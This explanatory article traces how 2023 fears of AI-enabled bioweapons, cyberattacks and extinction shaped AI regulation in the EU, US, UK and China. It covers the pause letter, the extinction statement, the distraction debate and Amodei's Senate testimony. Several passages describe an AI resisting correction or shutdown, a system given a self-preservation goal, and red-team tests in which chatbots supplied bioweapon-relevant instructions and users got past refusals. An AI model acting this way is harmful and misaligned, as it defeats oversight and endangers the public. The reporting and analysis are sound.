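# How fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons shaped AI regulation in 2023

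## What governments feared in 2023 and the terms they used

In 2023 the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and the G7 group of rich democracies adopted, agreed or proposed measures, some binding and some voluntary, on generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content from patterns learned in training. That year, researchers and heads of AI companies warned that the technology could help people mount large cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and some also warned of human extinction. Such fears had previously played little part in AI regulation, which at the end of 2022 dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy, product safety and, in China, online content.

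### AI regulation at the end of 2022

The EU was considering the most ambitious bill. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk. According to the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2021), the bill banned some harmful practices, set mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and included transparency rules for some others. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe this as a product-safety approach and record that civil society groups and some academics wanted more attention to fundamental rights. This debate was about consumer products and civil liberties rather than biological weapons.

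In October 2022 the Biden administration published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) listed everyday harms: automated systems that wrongly denied benefits to older people, falsely accused students of cheating or led to the arrest of innocent people. "Safe and effective systems" came first among the Blueprint's five protections, but this meant safety for the patient, tenant or job applicant subject to the system. AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks do not appear. Axios, in *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022), called federal regulation of the technology "minimal or nonexistent".

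China already had binding rules. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) covers two sets, one on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, and one on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. Officials signed the deep synthesis rules five days before ChatGPT came out. Providers had to watermark what their tools made, review users' prompts and the results, and keep out "fake news". They also had to assess the security of tools whose output "might involve national security", though the concern was what people would see. Sheehan traces both sets to a news app whose algorithm chose stories when the Communist Party wanted to choose them, and to a craze for face-swap videos. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank in Washington, called information control a central goal of both sets and of the draft rules on generative AI that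 followed in 2023.

### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Little more than two months later, it had over 100 million monthly users, according to an estimate by the bank UBS reported in Fortune (2023). No consumer app had grown so fast. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, as Gstrein and colleagues note, and exposed a gap in their bill, which classified AI by purpose. A chatbot has no single purpose, since it can draft letters, write code and answer chemistry questions.

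GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and its improvement over GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, made the speed of progress hard to ignore. From then on, officials had to consider models that did not yet exist. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the AI safety summit it held that November, reported that GPT-3.5 had scored below most human test-takers on calculus questions, while GPT-4 scored around the human median. The paper also warned that developers could not reliably predict which new abilities a larger model would have, and that users often found abilities that testing before release had missed.

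A *general-purpose AI model* is a model trained on broad data that can do many different tasks. In 2023, people often called it a foundation model. Most such models are generative, but some generative models are not general-purpose. For example, the UK government left the image generator DALL·E 3 out of its paper because it was too narrow. *Frontier AI* means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day, so the models it covers change over time. GPT-4 was frontier AI in 2023 but would not qualify in 2026.

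An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, run and alter. Some of these models are also open source, which requires releasing more, such as the code and training data. Governments worried about misuse care that the release is permanent. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can monitor customers and cut them off. Once the parameters are public, as the UK government pointed out, others can cheaply remove the safety features and use the model unobserved, though openness also helps research, including safety research.

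The US executive order of October 2023 uses the term *dual-use foundation model* for models that could pose serious security risks. In the EU AI Act, *systemic risk* means large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the UK summit, instead uses *systemic risk* for harms that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, such as job losses.

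### Misuse, loss of control and extinction

Public debate in 2023 often treated three different fears as one. *Catastrophic misuse* means people deliberately using AI to cause mass casualties or very large damage. The usual examples are cyberattacks and CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). *Loss of control* means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster for humanity. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the word "extinction" into headlines.

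Misuse and loss of control are ways harm might come about, while extinction is a level of harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, for which his threshold is several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Either misuse or loss of control could in principle cause harm that severe, or far less.

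Suppose a criminal gang uses a chatbot to write malicious software that shuts down a country's hospitals for a week. Patients die and the costs run into billions. This is only misuse, because the model did what its users asked and the attack did not threaten humanity's survival.

A UK government paper described a case that would begin as misuse and might end as loss of control, in which a bad actor gives a capable system the goal of preserving itself. The paper argued that a system could take control from people on its own initiative only if it had both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome countermeasures. It said people could also lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another because the machine is cheaper or better, until taking control back becomes impractical. It called loss of control as a catastrophic risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". It reported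 that experts disagreed about the size of the danger from biological weapons, but expressed little doubt that AI would keep lowering the barriers for less skilled attackers.

The distinction matters for regulation because the remedies differ. Chin's remedies for deliberate misuse include checking customers' identities, detecting and disrupting malicious users, and strengthening security around the model. His remedies for unintended harm include accountability rules and analysis of why systems failed. A duty to verify customers' identities would do very little about a model that escapes its developer's control.

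### Uplift

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. A chatbot that explains how a pathogen spreads may provide no uplift if a library offers the same information. To measure uplift, researchers give two comparable groups the same task, one with the model and the other with only the usual tools.

In a hypothetical study, 10% of people finish a task with a search engine and 15% finish it with a model. The uplift is 5 percentage points. The same result can be described as a 50% increase in the success rate, which sounds much more alarming, or as a failure rate of 85% among people who had the model. Without the search-engine group, the study would report only the 15%, and readers might credit all of it to the model.

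Small studies cannot settle the matter either. With 100 people in each group, luck alone would produce a gap of five or more successes more than a quarter of the time. A study would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

In 2023 nobody had evidence of that quality. The UK government wrote that it was unclear whether frontier models helped more than web search in biology and chemistry, because studies did not yet control for web search. It judged that the models then available gave limited uplift in cyberattacks because they often invented answers or gave unhelpful ones, but it expected the uplift to grow.

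Instead, governments relied largely on *red-teaming*, which means testing a model by trying to make it show dangerous abilities or behaviour. A red team can establish that a model will give a dangerous instruction if someone words the request cleverly enough. This does not establish whether the instruction helps an attacker more than an afternoon of searching would, and much of the disagreement about the 2023 warnings is over that question.

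### Training compute

A regulator who wants to single out the most capable models needs something to count before anyone has tested them. Several governments settled on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations that a chip performs each second.)

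Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much, or four operations. Two and four make six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

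6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A developer with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40% of that speed, would finish in about 18 days. An outsider can check a developer's figure by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of top speed the chips achieved.

The short formula leaves out some operations, notably the extra ones that long texts require, but its estimates are close. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those active parameters.

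Compute is a much rougher measure of danger. Erben and colleagues defend it as the best proxy available before release, because developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it. They also concede that its link with ability has weakened as companies gain more from work done after the main training run, including letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Better algorithms also weaken this link. The UK government cited research which found that they roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. At that rate, matching the 70-billion-parameter example three years later would take only an eighth of the operations, and a legal threshold fixed in 2023 would miss models as able as those it once caught.

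### A timeline of 2023

- 10 January: China's rules on deep synthesis take effect.
- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, publishes an open letter that calls for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.
- 11 April: China publishes draft rules on generative AI.
- 16 May: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urges a US Senate subcommittee to license the most powerful models.
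- 20 May: G7 leaders meeting in Hiroshima start a joint process on generative AI.
- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit group, publishes the statement on extinction.
- 14 June: The European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act, the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI.
- 13 July: China publishes its final rules on generative AI, in force from 15 August.
- 21 July: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
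- 25 July: Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns a US Senate subcommittee about biological weapons.
- 30 October: President Biden signs the executive order on AI.
- 30 October: The G7 publishes its code of conduct for AI developers.
- 1–2 November: The UK holds the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 8 December: EU negotiators reach a political agreement on the AI Act.

### Judging whether a fear drove a measure

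The order of events does little to prove that the warnings shaped the rules. A warning in July and an order in October may be unrelated, and much of the EU's bill predated the warnings. Sheehan instead starts from the finished text of a rule and traces each part back to its origin. Three questions apply the same idea to the measures of 2023.

1. Does the official text name the harm?
2. Which provision is hard to explain without it?
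3. What else could explain the measure?

Whether a document names a threat is the easiest thing to check, but it is also the easiest to overrate, because a preamble can mention biological weapons while the articles that follow do nothing about them. Broad phrases such as "safety" or "national security" are even weaker evidence, given what "national security" meant in China's deep synthesis rules.

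Individual provisions are better evidence of what shaped a law, because somebody had to argue for them. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, for example, include a clause on fair pay and adequate rest for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Sheehan traces the clause to a 2020 magazine article about the dangers delivery riders faced, which caused a public outcry. The Party's worries about news do not explain it. If fear of AI-made weapons shaped a measure, the measure should contain a similar provision, such as a duty to test whether models can help with pathogens.

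Rival explanations need the most careful consideration, because one provision can serve several purposes. A legislator might support a compute threshold out of fear that the most capable models will be misused, or solely to spare small companies the paperwork, since only rich developers can afford to train models above the threshold.

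## The researchers' warnings of human extinction

Between March and May 2023, prominent AI researchers publicly warned three times that AI might lead to disaster for humanity. The first warning was an open letter that made many demands. The last was a one-sentence statement, without demands, that political leaders in Britain and the EU later quoted.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that other AI research could continue and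 that existing products could stay on the market.

The letter also lists tasks for governments: new AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The item on computing power resembles the compute thresholds that several governments later adopted, though regulators had their own practical reasons to measure compute.

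More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the six-month pause letter in March, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Elon Musk. By September, more than 30,000 people had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

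The letter's signatories asked about propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". The letter does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. The closest it comes is a footnote that lists gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, among the technologies that society has held back.

They also left "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained about this in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute's FAQs used "larger than GPT-4", a different test that was no easier to apply because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size.

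No pause followed. In 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Its statement has about 134,000 signatures, four times as many as the pause letter.

### Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, announced at the start of May that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reports that misuse was one of his main worries and that he found it hard to see how anyone could stop "bad actors" from using the technology. He also expected more fake content and fewer jobs. He thought companies should not scale their systems up further until they understood whether they could control them.

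Hinton had not signed the pause letter. In Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he called a pause "utterly unrealistic", although he shared the signatories' fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He said the remedy for climate change was easy to name, because people could stop burning carbon, but with AI it was "not at all clear what you should do". He wanted a large research effort to find out, which gave legislators little to enact beyond research funding.

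### The statement on extinction

The 22-word statement of 30 May begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) notes that the preamble was more than twice as long. In it, the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion.

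More than 350 people had signed the one-sentence statement when Goudarzi reported on it that day. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Hinton, Bengio and Russell; professors at Chinese universities; specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology; and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign. Hinton and Bengio had disagreed about a pause, and a pause would have delayed the next model from Sam Altman's company, OpenAI, but all three signed the statement.

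They could do so partly because the statement leaves out how AI might kill everyone, how likely that is, and who should do what about it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, added a little detail in the press release. He called for global action and said that governments were also grappling with immediate risks such as malicious use and misinformation.

### The reasoning behind the fear

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find that the literature traces extinction either to accidents and misuse or to loss of control. Loss of control is the more prominent route, and the argument for it has five steps:

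1. People cannot specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running, acquire resources and protect the goal itself.
3. A system that can improve its own intelligence might quickly surpass people.
4. When people notice that it is pursuing the wrong goal and try to correct it or switch it off, it will resist.
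5. By then it is far more capable than they are, so it wins.

If an AI's abilities grow slowly in step 3, people have time to discover and correct a badly specified goal.

In 2023 the evidence for this route was reasoning and expert opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a much-quoted survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on human-level AI leading to an outcome such as extinction. The figure shows that the worry extended beyond a fringe, but it is much weaker evidence of the true probability, because there is no record of similar events to check the guesses against.

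### Why leaders quoted the sentence

In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the one-sentence extinction warning in full to the European Parliament on 13 September. She attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts, then proposed a global framework for AI with three parts. The first was the AI Act, a bill from the Commission she led. Another would let start-ups train models on European supercomputers. The remaining part included a global panel of experts like the one that advises governments on climate change.

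The statement about extinction cannot have prompted the Act, which was two years older, or the plan to give start-ups cheap computing on supercomputers, which does nothing to reduce the risk. The expert panel fits the warning better, but von der Leyen also wanted it to study the benefits of AI.

Six weeks later, British prime minister Rishi Sunak (2023) quoted the same sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, but only after warning of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and cyberattacks. He presented loss of control as the least likely danger and told the public not to lose sleep over it. He said the UK would not "rush to regulate" and instead announced an institute to test models.

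Von der Leyen used the sentence to hurry a law along, while Sunak used it in a speech that argued for waiting. Both uses were consistent with the sentence because it contains no policy. A leader can agree that something should be a priority without finding money for it, confronting a company or deciding what to drop, whereas endorsing the pause letter would have meant asking OpenAI to stop work.

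The signatories added to the statement's influence. Sunak argued that when the biggest developers warn of a risk, leaders have a responsibility to take it seriously. The statement also compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which put it among the dangers that governments already regard as their job to address.

Lawmakers have to specify who must do what and how an inspector would check compliance. The goal of preventing extinction gives them no basis for such rules, but the goal of preventing misuse does. A government can require a developer to test whether a model helps with pathogens, a company that makes DNA to order to screen its customers, or a cloud provider to check who is renting its chips. People who mainly feared loss of control could support the same tests, since these would give governments information about what the labs were developing. Bengio and Russell, who had signed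 both documents, testified with Dario Amodei of Anthropic at the Senate hearing in July, where biological weapons became a central theme.

### The distraction argument

Other researchers thought that all this was doing harm. In its simplest form, their argument runs as follows:

1. Attention, money and political time for AI are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of them away from the harms that AI already causes.
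3. Governments do not regulate harms that they are not attending to.
4. Talk of extinction therefore leaves present harms unregulated.

The Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, made a version of this case on 31 March in reply to the pause letter. Its researchers said it was dangerous to be distracted by an imagined utopia or apocalypse. They listed the harms they considered real: exploited workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their models produce. They also wanted the people affected, such as gig workers, artists and migrants at automated borders, to have a say.

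DAIR went too far when it wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, among which it counted synthetic media. The signatories had asked about propaganda and called for watermarking, a demand DAIR itself agreed with. DAIR's criticism does hold for workers and artists, whose labour and data the letter never mentions.

*Nature* took up the argument in a June editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editors comparing talk of doom to a magician's sleight of hand. They thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Swoboda and colleagues summarise a further complaint, that the doomsday story let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. These mechanisms differ from the one in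 premise 2, because even a government with unlimited attention would regulate badly if it listened only to the companies it was regulating.

Price, a philosopher, replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He used commercial aviation as a rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in 10 million per flight, and he argued that people should accept no greater risk from a technology that might end the species. An estimate of 5% is about 500,000 times higher.

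Price accepted as reasonable the objection that the rule would forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a catastrophe large enough to outweigh its tiny probability. But Price answered that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. That is a good reason for governments to look into the risk of extinction, but it doesn't show whether doing so has set back work on present harms. On that question, Price recommended caring about both, as did Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. The Future of Life Institute took the same position in October 2023, when it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter asking for three US policies to address present harms and emerging threats together.

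Much of this dispute comes from a disagreement about how likely extinction is. People who think the risk is imaginary will see any time spent on it as wasted, even if that time would not otherwise have gone to algorithmic bias, while those who put the risk at 5% will think the time well spent even if it is taken from work on bias. Premise 2 can still be tested separately, because it is a claim about cause and effect.

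Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction had attracted funding for generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. The researchers added that more investment could also pay for work on present problems. They answered the claim that executives dominated the debate by noting that academics, politicians and civil society figures had also signed the extinction statement. This reply is weaker, because a long list of signatories does not show whom ministers met. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

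### Experiments on the public

The best evidence on premise 2 comes from three online experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, who registered their hypotheses in advance. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and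 how large the impact would be.

If the distraction argument is right, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about immediate harms than people in the control group. The table shows the differences between the two groups. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses, and three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck even if the headlines had no effect. The last column therefore shows P values adjusted for the number of tests. A value below 0.05 is the usual sign of a real effect.

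| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
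| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction raised belief in AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Only the second experiment gives the distraction argument any support. Readers of the extinction headlines in that experiment rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category.

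In every group of the third experiment, participants tended to think immediate harms, such as misinformation and job losses, were more likely than existential ones. This was true even of participants who had just seen five headlines about the end of humanity.

Each experiment tested only the effect of reading five headlines in a single sitting, whereas the coverage of 2023 went on for months. By February 2024, members of the control group had also had eight months to read about the extinction statement. If the coverage had already changed their priorities, the comparison would not show it. Hoes put the finding cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems.

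### A count of Swedish opinion pieces

Newspapers have limited space, so counting what they print is another way to test the argument. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish papers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were mainly about AI. Three academics divided up the articles and classified each by the risk central to its argument. They counted 31 about short-term risks, such as racial bias in police software, 11 about long-term or existential risks, and 32 that did not centre on risk.

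Articles on short-term and long-term risk both became more common after ChatGPT appeared, but those on short-term risk increased more, the opposite of what would be expected if extinction were crowding out other concerns. One mathematician wrote four of the articles on long-term risk. Politicians wrote none of them, and most of the politicians' articles did not focus on any risk. Sweden might have been expected to show more crowding out than most countries, because the physicist Max Tegmark, who initiated the pause letter, is well known in its media.

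The sample is small, however, and covers opinion pieces, a small part of what newspapers publish. The count also cannot show how many articles editors would have printed on bias or surveillance if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Lawmakers' time

The argument is about regulation, so the public's worries are only part of the matter. A survey participant can give both bias and extinction the highest rating, but legislators and officials have limited time, and the hours they spend on a hearing or bill about model testing are not available for one about hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank harms, which forces a choice, but even a public ranking would not show how legislators use their time. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention as an open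 question.

To find out whether the extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms, someone would have to count hearings, bills, staff and budgets before and after the spring of 2023, and then estimate what would have happened without the warnings. That estimate is difficult because ChatGPT made legislators more interested in nearly every AI harm, so time spent on present harms could have risen even if talk of extinction kept it from rising further.

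Some scholars believe the extinction story holds regulation back. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that this and other stories about AI's future narrow the range of policies that governments consider. They reached this view by closely reading one text from each of three camps, none of them by a legislator. They also credit scholars of present harms with informing the EU AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those warning of extinction had become dominant.

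Legislators' actions in the weeks after the pause letter also fit the distraction argument poorly. According to Reuters, a committee of EU lawmakers responded to the letter by calling for a global summit on AI. By early May the committee had also agreed on proposals that would make companies such as OpenAI disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, which was close to what DAIR had asked for. One committee's work in one spring proves little, but its members evidently had time to address both the letter's concerns and DAIR's.

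*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee listed cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term security risks. It considered catastrophic risks less likely but did not rule them out.

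## The warning to the US Senate about biological weapons

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Unlike the statement on extinction, his testimony gave a mechanism and a time frame, so it can be checked against later evidence.

### The finding and the forecast

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) grouped the risks of AI by how soon they would arise. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, while loss of control and existential risk were further off and, he thought, too abstract to regulate directly. He asked the senators to focus on the years in between, when he expected models to become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them on a large scale. He was most worried about biology, though he suspected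 similar dangers in cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology.

He told the Senate that some steps towards a biological weapon require specialist knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Over six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI models could supply that knowledge. They found that the models of July 2023 could supply some of it, but "incompletely and unreliably".

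Amodei said that "a straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, between July 2025 and July 2026, unless someone put safeguards in place. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, shows that he told senators to prepare for 2025 or 2026, with "some chance of 2024".

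Amodei based his expectation of fast progress on three trends, which he multiplied together to get a rough measure of a model's power. By his figures, the number of chips that companies used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Together these give

- at the low end, 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times more power each year
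- at the high end, 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times more power each year.

Power would grow 32-fold over two years at the low rate and 8,000-fold over three years at the high rate. Growth on that scale makes it plausible that models would improve a great deal, but it doesn't establish what they would be able to do. The forecast also depended on the claims that more power would give models the missing biological knowledge and that lacking this knowledge was what kept an untrained person from making a weapon.

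Amodei's forecast was conditional on safeguards not being added. AI companies did add them, so the absence of an attack would not prove him wrong. The fairest test of the forecast is to measure what people can do with models whose safeguards are switched off or easy to get around.

### The unpublished study

Anthropic did not publish the study. Amodei described it only in outline, offered the senators private briefings, and said the officials who had already heard the results found them "disquieting". Secrecy was reasonable, because a list of the steps a chatbot explains well would help an attacker. But the public could not check the questions or the scoring, or find out whether a search engine would have done as well.

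In December, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) gave a Senate forum some details. He said his biosecurity company had been testing models for Anthropic since February, which fits the dates in Amodei's testimony. His staff, who had advanced degrees in the field, wrote several dozen questions about critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge. They asked each one at least ten times because a model's answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

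The company also put more than a dozen questions to versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. This comparison is the closest thing to published data supporting the extrapolation. It covers about a year of progress, and Amodei extended the trend for two or three more years. Casagrande was more pessimistic and thought models able to truly aid misuse might exist in 2024.

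He also acknowledged that the work had not established whether the knowledge was enough to make a weapon, or whether a model supplied it better than a search engine or a library. He said nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to find out.

Amodei's commercial interests are another reason to want independent evidence. He ran Anthropic, which sold AI models, and at the hearing he accepted as "broadly correct" press reports that Google had invested $300 million in the company for a stake of at least 10%. He wanted Congress to make new models pass safety tests before release. Anthropic already did such testing, and smaller rivals might have struggled to pay for it. Warning that a product will soon be dangerously capable also advertises it. But Amodei told the senators that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. Such a slowdown would have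 hurt Anthropic too.

### The senators' reactions

Bartz's report for Reuters was titled *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, but the transcript shows that the senators' questions ranged more widely. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened the questioning with threats to the 2024 election. Amy Klobuchar asked about faked political videos and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and musicians' incomes. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips from Taiwan and the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened material for ChatGPT.

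Blumenthal took up the biological warning most directly, but he merged misuse with loss of control. He spoke of a superhuman AI that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus", and thought such systems were perhaps only a couple of years away. Amodei's estimate of two to three years had been for people misusing models, and he replied that risks from truly autonomous models would probably come later, though perhaps not much later. Blumenthal wanted an agency that would deal with both kinds of risk by setting standards, enforcing them and researching defences against AI that nobody could switch off.

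The other two witnesses also mentioned biological weapons, though neither focused on them. Stuart Russell wanted the government to force companies to withdraw systems that broke certain rules, including any that helped terrorists build such weapons. Yoshua Bengio warned that open-weight models would let people with little expertise do harm as the models improved.

The proposal to test AI models suited everyone. Amodei said testing could begin with one danger and later cover many, from misinformation to models that copy themselves. Blumenthal listed it alongside licensing companies that do high-risk work, an idea he and Hawley later included in their legislative proposals. Blumenthal also asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, since one company had apparently used graduate students while Anthropic had used leading experts. Amodei agreed that testers needed to be highly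 expert, but cared more that the rules could change as people learned which tests worked.

Congress was still taking evidence on the subject more than two years later. In *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, Pannu (2025) addressed a House subcommittee that held a hearing on AI and biosecurity in December 2025.

### Test tubes at the White House

White House officials received a more concrete warning than the senators did. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed the officials using a box slightly larger than a Rubik's Cube. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients for a recipe that a chatbot had provided. If assembled correctly, the ingredients could have produced something capable of causing a pandemic.

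Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had prepared the demonstration in 2023, according to *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, a New York Times article reposted by the MIT Media Lab. He asked ChatGPT for help, received accurate instructions and put the unassembled materials into the tubes.

This was vivid evidence that a chatbot would give such instructions and that a person could buy the materials, but poor evidence of uplift. Esvelt is an expert who could tell a good answer from a bad one, he stopped before assembly, and nobody tried the same exercise with a search engine.

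Esvelt also co-wrote the best-known public study of that year, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), which reported a classroom exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, with a limit of 25 questions, and several other chatbots. Each group got answers about which pathogens might cause a pandemic and how someone might obtain them. Two groups had to get around occasional refusals, and the third met none.

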